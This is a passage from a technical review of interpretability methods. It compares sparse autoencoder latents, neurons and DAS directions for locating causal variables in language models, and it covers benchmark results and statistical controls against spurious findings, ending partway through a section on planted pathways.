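Some latents respond to several unrelated things. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of dictionaries and ranked latents by dominance, the share of the total activation each contributes on an input. The most dominant latents were consistently harder to interpret and more often had near-duplicates. The ten latents that fired most often contributed 7.8 per cent of the activation in the median dictionary and more than 30 per cent in some. An average over all latents gives these few almost no weight, so a dictionary can score well even if the latents that fire most often each respond to several unrelated things.

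A latent with more than one meaning is easy to mislabel in a search. If it fires on both Japanese cities and chemical formulas, a dataset of cities will show only the first meaning. Reading a random sample of the ordinary texts that activate it, including those that activate it only weakly, should reveal the second.

A mixed latent might also be a parasite feature, which would be more serious, but this is still a conjecture by Sutter and colleagues. Zhang and Wang's measurements do not establish it, because they cover how well a description predicts when a latent fires, not whether its decoder joins two unrelated directions. A researcher could test a suspicious latent by splitting its decoder direction into parts, as Leask and colleagues did, and swapping each part separately. If swapping the part that represents the country has no effect and swapping another part changes the answer, the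 latent does not support the claim about the country.

Overlap between latents is easier to establish because it can be calculated from their decoder directions. In a model with 2,304 coordinates, 65,536 directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. If they are spread as evenly as possible, the cosine similarity between two of them typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, but the squared similarities of one latent with all the others add up to about 27 on average. Some pairs have a cosine similarity far greater in magnitude than 0.02.

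Suppose the country latent writes along (0.8, 0.6), and the model reads the country along the same direction. A second latent writes along (1, 0) and represents the script used locally to write a city's name. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so raising the script latent by 1 changes the model's reading of the country by 0.8. A search could then report that the script latent carries the country. Swapping the country latent can disturb the script in the same way, which lowers the Iso score and may lead the search to reject the right latent.

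To tell the two latents apart, the researcher can remove from each direction the part that lies along the other. The script latent becomes (0.36, −0.48), which has no effect on the reading of the country. The country latent becomes (0, 0.6), which still changes that reading by 0.36. If neither keeps an effect, as with near-duplicates, the swaps cannot distinguish them, and the researcher should treat them as one set.

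Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, proved that the side effects of changing one latent have an upper bound that grows with the squared similarities between decoder directions. To reduce these effects, they penalized overlap between the directions in a dictionary at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, then fine-tuned the model around the dictionary. In one arithmetic problem, they replaced the latent for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about "Aquaman" and still reached the correct answer, 624. Across 3,960 problems with swapped names, the penalty made such edits more isolated and barely changed the model's ordinary accuracy.

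This method is less suitable for finding out how an existing model works. Miller and colleagues changed the model to fit the dictionary, so a variable found afterwards may be cleanly separated because of the fine-tuning. They measured the side effects of edits but did not measure how often overlap leads a search to the wrong latent. To study an unmodified model, a researcher can penalize overlap in the dictionary alone, check how much worse reconstruction becomes, and see whether the search still selects the same part of the activation.

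## Dictionary latents compared with neurons and learned directions

Researchers can swap latents, neurons or learned directions in the same way and compare how often each swap produces the predicted answer. In most of these comparisons, directions learned with DAS have scored highest, and latents have done no better than neurons. Dictionaries have worked better for explaining a behaviour with few units and for finding concepts that nobody named beforehand.

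### Cities in GPT-2 small

In 2024, Chaudhary and Geiger tested four public dictionaries for GPT-2 small on facts about which country and continent each of 40 cities is in. One was OpenAI's TopK dictionary. Another, by Joseph Bloom, used the standard ReLU design with a penalty on coefficient size. Apollo Research trained the other two end to end, with an extra loss that kept the model's output close to the original. For one of these two, the training also kept the activations of later layers close to their original values.

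Chaudhary and Geiger learned a mask over the latents of each dictionary and another over the neurons, and ran DAS to see how well a supervised search could perform. The table shows the results, as percentages, for swaps at layer 1 that should change the country but not the continent. The last column is the share of city questions that the model still answers correctly from the unedited reconstruction.

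| Units swapped | Country changed | Continent kept | Average | Knowledge left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 100 |
| DAS directions | 94 | 93 | 94 | 100 |
| OpenAI (TopK) | 95 | 51 | 73 | 95 |
| Bloom (ReLU) | 49 | 36 | 43 | 56 |
| Apollo, output loss | 84 | 24 | 54 | 67 |
| Apollo, output and later-layer loss | 86 | 33 | 59 | 1 |

Only the TopK dictionary kept up with the neurons, and its two-point lead means little with about 320 test swaps.

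Matching the neurons' score was also a weak test. When the target was the country, the neuron mask swapped 89 per cent of the neurons, which is close to swapping the whole activation. A full swap changes nearly every country and keeps the continent only if both cities are on the same one. The 1,600 pairs are probably all the combinations of 40 cities, and enough of them may share a continent to explain most of the 46 per cent. When the target was the continent, the neuron mask swapped only 12 per cent of the neurons, kept 97 per cent of the countries and gave the right continent 48 per cent of the time. A search can therefore average about 70 on this dataset without separating the two attributes. The mask over the TopK dictionary swapped roughly 70 per cent of the active latents, with a similar result.

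Lost information explains some of the low scores. With Bloom's dictionary, the model could no longer answer nearly half of the questions even before any latents were swapped. But at layer 5, the model still answered 83 to 84 per cent of the questions from the reconstructions of the two Apollo dictionaries, and their average score was only 44. The main problem at that layer seems to be how these dictionaries divide the information among their latents. At layer 1, the model could answer almost nothing from the second Apollo dictionary's reconstruction, yet swapping its latents changed the country 86 per cent of the time. This is hard to explain if the swaps discarded the error term, as the reconstruction test does.

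Chaudhary and Geiger conclude from the DAS scores that separate linear subspaces encode the country and the continent, and that a dictionary whose latents spanned those subspaces could score equally well. That conclusion assumes that DAS found directions the model uses.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues made a broader comparison in their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, using larger models and the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries. They used the same kind of mask to select latents, principal components and neurons.

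Two of the tasks are multiple-choice questions, one set about the colours of objects and one about school science. The hypothesised algorithm finds the position of the right option, called the answer order, and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the right option is second in the base and fourth in the source. Replacing the base's answer order with the source's should make the model give the base's fourth letter, even if the source labels its options differently.

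The table gives interchange accuracy, in per cent, at each method's best layer.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Latents | Whole activation | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer order, colours, Gemma 2 2B | 93 | 84 | 81 | 65 | 77 | 33 |
| Answer order, colours, Llama-3.1-8B | 91 | 73 | 74 | 65 | 68 | 33 |
| Answer order, science, Gemma 2 2B | 88 | 80 | 81 | 70 | 74 | 33 |
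| Continent of a city, Gemma 2 2B | 85 | 71 | 70 | 72 | 62 | about 50 |
| Country of a city, Gemma 2 2B | 67 | 65 | 53 | 56 | 57 | about 50 |
| Carry-the-one, Gemma 2 2B | 35 | 43 | 44 | 44 | 35 | 26 |
| Carry-the-one, Llama-3.1-8B | 65 | 58 | 56 | 55 | 45 | 26 |

The last column estimates the score of a swap that has no effect. This score is above zero because for some pairs the expected answer is the base's own. In the multiple-choice tasks, one of the three source types changes only the letters, so a third of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged. The same is true of about a quarter of the swaps in the addition task and about half of those for cities, where half of the questions ask about an attribute that the swap should not affect. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, checked two of these figures by swapping random subspaces of the same size as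 those DAS used, and got 33 per cent for answer order and 26 per cent for the carry.

For the country of a city in Gemma 2 2B, the latents' score of 56 is only about 6 points above the floor set by a swap that does nothing, while DAS scores about 17 points above that floor.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that latents generally fail to improve on neurons, though the gap varies a good deal by task. In Gemma 2 2B, latents did as well as neurons for a city's continent (72 against 71) and language (59 against 58), and slightly better than principal components for all three city attributes. They did much worse than both neurons and principal components for answer order. On the colour questions, averaged over all layers of Gemma 2 2B, DAS scored 77, neurons 63 and latents 51.

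For answer order, latents also scored below a swap of the whole activation, which involves no search. A mask over neurons can always match that swap by selecting every neuron, but a mask over latents cannot because it leaves out the source's error term. Latents scored below the full swap for the answer letter too. For the colour questions in Gemma 2 2B, swapping the whole activation transferred the letter every time, while the neuron mask reached 99 per cent and the latent mask 90 per cent. This task did not require separating the letter from other information, so the latents' lower score must come from the dictionary or the training of the mask.

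The latents fell short of the whole activation on both the colour and science questions, probably partly because of the dictionaries' reconstruction error. Poor training may explain the shortfall on the colour questions, which have only 110 training examples for a mask over thousands of latents, but it is a less likely explanation for the science questions, which have 2,251. Running both tasks on unedited reconstructions would show how much of the shortfall comes from reconstruction error.

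#### How much depends on training

Small gaps in the benchmark may be unrelated to the choice between latents, neurons and directions. Mueller and colleagues did not thoroughly tune any method. Muratore and Mathis developed a variant of DAS that needs no labelled pairs because its training targets come from the model's own probabilities for a list of possible answers. At its best layer, the variant scored higher than the published DAS results for several variables, but the two methods did equally well when trained on the same data for the same number of steps. In one of their experiments on answer order, a poorer choice of source prompts during training lowered the score by 5.6 points.

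The carry scores differ between versions of the benchmark's paper. The table uses the scores from the version that Muratore and Mathis could reproduce with the released code.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report what happened when the benchmark invited outside entries. One team entered the contest for causal variables, with two extensions of DAS. One adds a small neural network with non-linear functions to the training of the directions, and the other adds only a single non-linear function. For cities in Llama-3.1-8B, both improved markedly on the DAS baseline:

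| Variable | DAS | With a small network | With one non-linear function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 83 | 89 | 89 |
| Country | 64 | 78 | 79 |
| Language | 70 | 79 | 79 |

For the carry, the team entered only the simpler extension, which scored 65, the same as DAS. But plain DAS is not an upper limit on what a supervised search can score. For the country of a city in Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between dictionaries and the best supervised method widened from 7 points to 22.

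Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear search may learn the variable itself rather than find it in the model, and they call for more controls. They used the extra functions only during training, so the proof that an unlimited non-linear map can fit almost any network may not apply to the finished directions. The simpler extension also did as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring, but neither fact shows that the model uses the directions.

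#### Classes of things in Qwen3

Zhang and colleagues found a similar result in October 2026 when they tried to change the category Qwen3-8B assigns to a subject without changing the subject's other attributes. For individual subjects such as Amsterdam, the average of the two scores was 41 per cent for latents, 43 for a neuron mask and 58 for DAS. For subjects that are classes, the averages were 40, 43 and 50. The methods ranked in the same order in Qwen3-4B.

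Both the latents and the neurons scored below 50 on this measure, which is what swapping nothing would score. Both still changed many answers, and for classes the latents changed more than DAS did (58 per cent against 51). But the latents also damaged other attributes, only 21 per cent of which survived.

Zhang and colleagues made several choices that put the dictionaries at a disadvantage. They trained small dictionaries, with two to four times as many latents as the activation has coordinates, on activations from the task's own prompts. They also selected latents with a classifier instead of a mask and discarded the error term. The result is therefore evidence about this way of using a dictionary more than about dictionaries in general.

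The alternatives did not localise the variable very precisely either. DAS used 1,024 of 4,096 dimensions, and the neuron mask for individual subjects selected 2,211 of 4,096 neurons. When the researchers applied DAS to four neighbouring layers at once, its average for individual subjects rose to 67 per cent. They take this to mean that the information is spread over several layers.

### Results that favour dictionaries

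#### Supervised dictionaries

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compared sparse autoencoders with supervised directions that involve no training on the model's output. They used indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where the model must name the person mentioned only once. Each sentence has three attributes: the repeated name, the other name and the order of the names. The direction for one value of an attribute is the average activation $a$ over sentences with that value, minus the overall average. For the name that occurs once (the indirect object, IO), it is

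$$u_{\text{IO}=x} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO}=x] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

Changing that name from John to Mary means subtracting the vector for John and adding the one for Mary. An edit counts as correct if the model then predicts the same next word as it would with the activation from a real sentence that has Mary in that place.

For the sparse autoencoders, a greedy search removed or added at most two latents to bring the activation as close as possible to the one from the real sentence. The search used only activations, not the model's answer, so it was not rewarded for finding a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. Without that check, a dictionary with one latent for every combination of names and order could pass by replacing the whole activation at once.

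Dictionaries with the standard design did clearly worse than the supervised directions. TopK dictionaries came close to them, as did gated dictionaries, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. A control dictionary whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values did much worse, so training helped.

This is the best evidence that latents can separate variables about as well as supervised directions, but the conditions were favourable. The successful dictionaries were trained on sentences from the task, and the researchers set the TopK dictionaries to three active latents per activation to match the three attributes they already knew about. Standard dictionaries did worse when trained on general web text than when trained on the task. Researchers who value dictionaries for describing patterns from outside the task would have to give that up to get these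 results.

#### Circuits with fewer units

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, asked how many units one needs to explain a behaviour. They studied how Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". They ranked latents by their estimated effect on the choice of verb and kept the strongest as a circuit $C$. Then they set every unit outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

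$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average preference for the right verb, $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average value. A circuit that explains all of this preference scores 1.

In Pythia-70M, about 100 dictionary latents explained most of the behaviour, while explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500. In Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding numbers were about 500 latents and 50,000 neurons. Removing a few latents was enough to destroy the ability, while doing so with neurons required removing hundreds or thousands.

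The difference is not explained by the dictionaries having more units to choose from. The dictionaries for Pythia-70M contain roughly 620,000 latents, and the model has 9,700 neurons at the same sites, so specifying one latent takes more bits than specifying one neuron. But picking out 100 of the latents still takes only about 1,400 bits, while picking out 1,500 of the neurons takes about 6,000.

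The error terms are a more serious problem. Marks and colleagues let a circuit include a dictionary's error term as a single unit, although it is a whole vector and may carry a lot of information. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, so they also tested circuits without error terms. Removing the error terms of the attention and MLP dictionaries did moderate damage, but removing those of the residual stream dictionaries badly disrupted the model and limited how much any circuit could explain. This matters because most searches for a causal variable take place in the residual stream.

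The comparison also depends on what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues counted any coordinate of a layer's output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead uses the hidden values inside each MLP, and its circuits perform as well as dictionary circuits with the same number of units. Much of the dictionaries' advantage may therefore come from comparing them with a poor set of neurons.

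Neither result concerns a particular variable. A circuit can explain the choice of verb even if no single part of it carries only the subject's number, and faithfulness does not measure whether other attributes stay the same.

#### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used latents to repair a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. In its training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could rely on gender alone. The researchers found the latents that most influenced its predictions. A person then read descriptions of what made each latent fire and marked those that concerned gender rather than profession. After the researchers switched off the marked latents, the classifier generalized better.

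The method, called SHIFT, is appealing because it works without examples that separate the two signals. DAS would need such examples, for instance biographies of female professors, to learn which answers should change when only the gender does. Neurons would not have helped much either, because a person has to understand each unit to judge it, and human raters in the same work found neurons much harder to interpret than latents.

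SHIFT has looser requirements than locating a variable does. It succeeds if switching off the marked latents removes most of gender's influence, even if some of them also carry other information. It doesn't have to show where the model stores gender, or that swapping those latents between two biographies would change only the gender.

### What a higher score can mean

Interchange accuracy does not measure how often a reported variable is spurious. Suppose a model has six of ten hypothesised variables. One method reports nine variables, including all six real ones, and another reports four, all of them real. The first method would probably have the higher average accuracy, although a third of its findings are false. To measure the share of false findings, a benchmark would need variables known to be absent from the model.

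DAS trains its directions to do exactly what the benchmark measures, so its lead over latents could come from localizing better or from exploiting shortcuts more.

How to interpret the scores for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B depends on whether the model has a carry variable. DAS scored 65, the latents 55, and a swap without effect 26. If the model stores the carry along some set of directions, DAS found more of it. But Mueller and colleagues consider it possible that the model has no carry variable. In that case the right result would have been a failure to find one, and the method with the lowest score would have come closest to it. Even a near-perfect score would not show that the variable exists, since a more flexible linear map later produced the expected sums reliably, apparently by joining unrelated directions.

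Greater freedom to exploit shortcuts can explain only DAS's advantage over the other methods, not the latents' poor results against neurons. A neuron mask can't learn new directions and has fewer parameters to adjust than a mask over latents, and swapping the whole activation involves no choice of what to swap. If these simpler methods transfer the answer order more often than latents do, the most likely reason is that the latents don't capture it cleanly or completely.

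Some evidence from outside the benchmark suggests that much of what DAS finds is real. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces for answer order on questions with one set of labels, then tested them on questions with other labels. When both prompts used lower-case letters, every swap moved the answer to the source's position. When the source used digits instead, swaps still worked at least 92 per cent of the time. A direction that only made certain letters more likely could not produce these results. However, when the base used digits, swaps worked less than half of the time. The model answers 95 per cent of such questions correctly, so it must also use some other mechanism for digits. DAS and the new method behaved alike in these tests.

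Another of their experiments shows that a subspace can score higher on the benchmark while representing the model less faithfully. They trained one subspace on the correct answers to 2,241 science questions and another on Gemma 2 2B's own probabilities for the same questions, about a fifth of which the model gets wrong. In 111 test pairs, the model had answered the source question wrongly, so a faithful swap should transfer that wrong answer. The subspace trained on the model's probabilities did so 85.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.1 per cent for the one trained on correct answers. But the subspace trained on correct answers scored slightly higher on the benchmark's own measure (71.5 against 70.0), which uses only questions the model gets right.

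Muratore and Mathis caution that interchange accuracy does not guarantee that a search has identified the variable, since several subspaces may support the same swaps. The score therefore ranks methods by their control over the output. It is also fair evidence of how well latents divide up the information compared with neurons, but it does not show how much of the difference between DAS and latents is due to better localization.

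### Concepts that nobody named beforehand

Some researchers think these comparisons test dictionaries on the wrong task. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better at acting on known ones. They call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer to the question, even if the concept itself is familiar.

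The main negative results for dictionaries concern concepts that the researcher specifies. One evaluation covered 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on latents from Gemma 2 9B did no better than classifiers trained on the model's activations, even when data were scarce or labels unreliable. In another evaluation, with 500 concepts, prompting and fine-tuning were both better than latents at making a model bring up a given concept. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would deprioritize research on sparse autoencoders.

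The positive results concern questions whose answer is a concept. Researchers have used latents to find out what predicts whether readers engage with a headline, and what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. Unlike a probe or DAS, a dictionary can supply candidate answers to such questions.

Peng and colleagues also suggest a reason for the poor results with known concepts: a reconstruction contains less information about the text than the original activation, which puts methods that work from latents at a disadvantage. They add that dictionaries may still improve at such tasks, and cite several recent favourable results.

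Peng and colleagues' argument explains the pattern in the benchmarks well, but they concede that dictionaries have no advantage when the concept is already known, as it is in causal variable localization when we search for the country variable. Dictionaries would be worth using there only if they prevented errors that other methods make, and Peng and colleagues do not claim that they do.

Discovery can still help earlier, when the researcher chooses a hypothesis. A researcher could list the latents that fire during addition and look for a different algorithm, rather than assume that the model carries the one. A latent that fires on numbers from 10 to 20, for example, might suggest that the model works with approximate sizes as well as digits. Marks and colleagues used latents this way in their study of verbs. They found some that detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others that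 detect where a relative clause ends, and others that promote the matching verb form. Together, these latents suggest how the model carries the subject's number past the words between the subject and the verb.

A hypothesis found this way still needs to be tested by intervention, because Guo and colleagues found that observing when latents fire does not establish what they do. Once the latents have suggested a variable, the researcher knows which concept to look for and can search for it with neurons or DAS as well as with the dictionary.

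## Testing whether a result is spurious

Suppose a mask over a dictionary's latents selects ten latents as representing the country a city is in, and swapping them gives the predicted answer for 75 per cent of held-out pairs. A researcher can test this result by repeating the whole search under conditions where it should fail, and then examining what the ten latents do in the model.

### Random dictionaries

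The first control is to run the same search in a dictionary that has learned little or nothing. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three kinds in which they restricted one part to random values:

- With a frozen decoder, each latent writes along a random direction that never changes, and training adjusts only when it fires.
- With a frozen encoder, a random direction determines which inputs can activate each latent. Training adjusts the threshold for firing and the direction the latent writes.
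- With a soft-frozen decoder, each latent's direction starts at random and may move, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

They then learned masks that change one attribute of a city and preserve the others, and averaged the Cause and Iso scores. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 active latents.

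| Dictionary | Variance explained | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Only the soft-frozen decoder matches the trained dictionary. The score drops to 0.55 with completely random directions, so the directions matter at this layer.

A soft-frozen direction is also not fully random, because training can move it part of the way toward a feature, although Korznikov and colleagues calculate that any latent's chance of being able to reach a given feature's exact direction is practically zero. If a latent's random starting direction $r$ is at right angles to a feature $f$, training can turn it into $0.8r + 0.6f$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting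 direction from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the highest possible similarity with the feature to 0.31. The editing score then fell only to 0.68, so this freedom explains at most part of the match.

The match shows that a good editing score is weak evidence of a well-learned dictionary. It does not show that trained dictionaries are useless, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a judgment of sparse autoencoders. Across two models, three sites and several designs, trained dictionaries had significantly better editing scores than frozen ones in 20 of 30 comparisons and explained more variance in all 30.

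The test is not very informative at the other two sites. Trained dictionaries scored about 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and 0.53 at layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. An empty swap can score 0.50, so the random dictionaries, at 0.48 to 0.52, had almost no room to score lower than the trained ones. Before running the test, a researcher should check that the trained dictionary clearly beats an empty swap.

For the country search, the researcher would train the frozen dictionaries on the same text, with the same width and sparsity, and learn a mask in each. If they also reach 75 per cent, the result is not evidence that the learned latents match anything in the model. If they reach only 55 per cent, training helped, but it may have done so by producing a latent that joins two unrelated directions. A result that relies on a dormant pathway can also pass this control, because it tests the dictionary and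 not the route by which a swap changes the answer.

Random directions are easy to beat, so the comparison should also include simple methods. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) steered a model of astronomical images along directions from 15 dictionaries, with interventions of equal size. All 15 beat a random direction, but 13 did worse than the simpler method of steering along the difference between two groups' average activations. Changing only the random seed moved a dictionary's score by up to 18.4 percentage points, so a single dictionary's apparent advantage could be due to its seed.

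### Random networks

A researcher can also keep the method and replace the model with one that cannot contain the variable. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applies this test to the step before the causal search. The researchers trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers with the same average and spread. A language model described what activates each latent, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in new texts activate it.

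In the larger models, these judgements were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones. Accuracy fell close to chance only when the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding. The random networks may have matched the trained ones because text already consists of many rare, separate items, and a random network preserves this structure. However, latents in the later layers of trained models fired on a wider variety of words than those of random networks, which mostly stayed tied to one word or a few.

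A latent that fires only on "Paris" can therefore exist in a network that knows nothing about France. To find out whether the causal search has the same weakness, the researcher has to repeat all of it on random networks: train a dictionary, learn a mask towards the same answers, and score it on held-out pairs. If $K$ random networks give $c$ scores at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

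$$p = \frac{1+c}{1+K}$$

With 19 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. Korznikov and colleagues needed roughly 12 GPU-hours per dictionary, so 19 dictionaries would take about 230 GPU-hours.

Passing this test is only weak evidence for a result found with a mask over latents. The mask cannot adjust directions, and the later layers of a random network have no tendency to produce the names of countries, so the search will probably fail there even if it would succeed for bad reasons in a trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests other comparisons, such as resetting single blocks of the network, rotating its representations at random or using partly trained checkpoints. A checkpoint that already writes fluent text but cannot yet place cities in countries is a harder test, because it has many directions that steer the output. Testing with nonsense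 variables, which exposed the supposed carry in Llama-3.1-8B as spurious, is harder still because it leaves the trained model unchanged.

### Many candidates and few test pairs

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon. Using the usual analysis, they tested many small regions of its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that appeared to respond.

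A dictionary creates the same problem. Suppose a researcher tests each of 16,384 latents and counts a result as significant if it would occur by chance at most 1 per cent of the time. If no latent has an effect, about $16{,}384 \times 0.01 \approx 164$ will still pass. If 100 latents have a real effect and all of them pass, the researcher will report about 263 latents, 62 per cent of them false positives.

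Dividing the 1 per cent by the number of tests would make even one false report unlikely, but it would also reject many real effects. A common compromise is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank $k$ at which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{m}$$

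where $m$ is the number of tests and $q$ is the accepted share of false findings. The researcher reports the first $k$ results. With $q = 0.1$ and the same 100 real effects, all of them strong, the threshold settles near 0.0007. The researcher then reports about 111 latents, of which about 11 are false.

#### Knockoffs

Latents also correlate with one another, so one may seem to track a label only because it often fires together with another that does. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* applies a method designed for this, called knockoffs. For every latent, the method generates an artificial copy of its coefficients. The copies have the same correlations with each other and with the other latents as the originals do, but the researcher generates them without using the labels. A classifier then receives originals and copies together, and the statistic for latent $j$ compares the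 weights they get:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, its copy is as likely as the original to receive the larger weight. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method selects every latent with $W_j$ of at least $t$, where $t$ is the smallest threshold for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j\ge t\}} \le q$$

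The experiment used 4,096 film review sentences, labelled as positive or negative, and a dictionary of 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M. With $q = 0.1$, the method selected 129 of the 512 latents it examined. The rule above implies that at most 11 latents had equally strong negative values.

The paper concludes that about a quarter of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and the rest do not. The second claim is too strong, because a latent can miss the threshold when its signal is weak or when it duplicates another latent. The 512 were also the most active latents, about 1.6 per cent of the dictionary, so the test left out the rarer ones. The guarantee also depends on how well a normal distribution, from which the copies were drawn, approximates the latents. A latent is exactly zero on most inputs, and one of the ten highest-ranked latents fired on only 5 per cent of the sentences.

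Knockoffs test only association, not whether the model uses the latent, which is their main limit for causal variable localization. Guo and colleagues raise this objection to error control during selection in general, because it leaves the effect of the intervention untested. Knockoffs are useful for shortening a list of candidates before swapping any of them. To control false discoveries among causal effects, the researcher should swap or remove each candidate and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values.

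#### How uncertain one accuracy is

Neither procedure applies directly to a mask, which produces one set of latents instead of thousands of separate tests. Here the researcher needs the uncertainty of a single interchange accuracy. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, sets out several ways to calculate it. If the researcher fixes the number $n$ of independent test swaps beforehand, the true accuracy lies within

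$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 320 swaps and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 7.6 percentage points either way. If the researcher tried 36 layers on the same swaps and reports the best, dividing the 5 per cent error among the layers widens the margin to 10.7 points. If the researcher checks the score after every swap and stops when it looks good, Asiaee's simplest valid interval is 15.7 points at the same sample size. A more elaborate version that adapts to the observed variance needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in Asiaee's experiments.

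All these intervals assume that the swaps are independent, but they aren't when the pairs reuse a few dozen cities. Resampling cities instead of pairs would account for this.

Asiaee also asks researchers to state which swaps an accuracy averages over. A score of 75 per cent on pairs of large European cities doesn't establish the same score on pairs from anywhere in the world, however narrow the interval around it. No interval can reveal a dormant pathway either.

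### Removing the selected latents

A successful swap shows that the ten latents can change the answer. If the model also relies on them to answer unedited prompts, removing them should make those answers worse. To test this, the researcher sets the latents' coefficients to zero, or to their average, on unedited prompts and checks whether the model gets the country wrong but still gets the continent right.

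Removing almost any latent does some damage, so the damage needs to be compared with that from removing other latents. In their study of latents that fire on a single word, Cho and colleagues paired each one with a random latent of similar average strength (within a factor of two) from the same dictionary. They removed each latent wherever it fired and measured the change in the logit of its word. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that removing the single-word latents did significantly more damage in 178 of 208 layers, drawn from seven combinations of model and dictionary. This held in all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, but in only 9 of 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B with dictionaries from the Gemma Scope family.

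How much damage a removal appears to do also depends on where researchers measure it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing latents in late layers lowered the word's final logit 13 to 30 times as much as removing them in early layers. Across the Gemma models, however, early removals disrupted the layers that followed 4 to 16 times as much as late removals did. A researcher who looks only at the final answer may therefore dismiss a finding from an early layer too soon.

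#### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also compensate for a removed component. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes, running them on ordinary training text. Later components often changed their behaviour and restored part of the lost effect, but the amount varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and sometimes they restored more than was lost.

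One reason that removing a component can have less effect than expected is the normalization before the output, which divides the activation by a measure of its size. Suppose a component adds 3 along the direction for "France", the other components add another 3, and the rest of the activation has length 8. The total length is 10, so the normalized value for "France" is 0.6. Without the component, the value along the direction is 3 and the total length is about 8.5, which gives 0.35 instead of the 0.30 expected from halving the signal. Rushing and Nanda also found small groups of neurons that counteract a removal.

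A small drop after removal does not refute the finding. The researcher can isolate the direct effect of the latents by holding later components at the values they had in the unedited run. Removing the variable from several layers at once also helps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the harder case of overdetermination, where several pathways can each produce the behaviour alone. If the model stores the country in two places, removing it from either one may change nothing, even though the model uses both.

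A large drop is not conclusive either, because a removal is itself an unnatural edit. In the dictionary whose latents write along the two diagonals, the source activation is (1, 0), and each latent has a coefficient of $\sqrt2$. Zeroing the first latent gives

$$(1,0) - \sqrt2\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1) = (0,-1)$$

The dormant coordinate moves from 0 to −1, and the model's output may change even though the model never used that coordinate. Zeroing both latents gives (−1, 0), which has no effect. Researchers should therefore compare removing the selected latents with removing the whole region they span, as Sutter and colleagues did when they removed the plane for the supposed carry.

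### Planted pathways

None of these checks directly shows whether a swap worked through a route that natural inputs never use. Tests for such routes are hard to evaluate because nobody knows which swaps use them in an ordinary model. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding such routes on purpose. They ran about 1.4 million interventions in 928 configurations, using GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

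They used two tasks. In one, the model has to continue a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the other, it has to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. The intervention takes place in the residual stream, and the planted pathway sits in an MLP two or four layers later. It consists of 24 units, each of which computes

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(u\cdot \tilde{x} - b\big)$$

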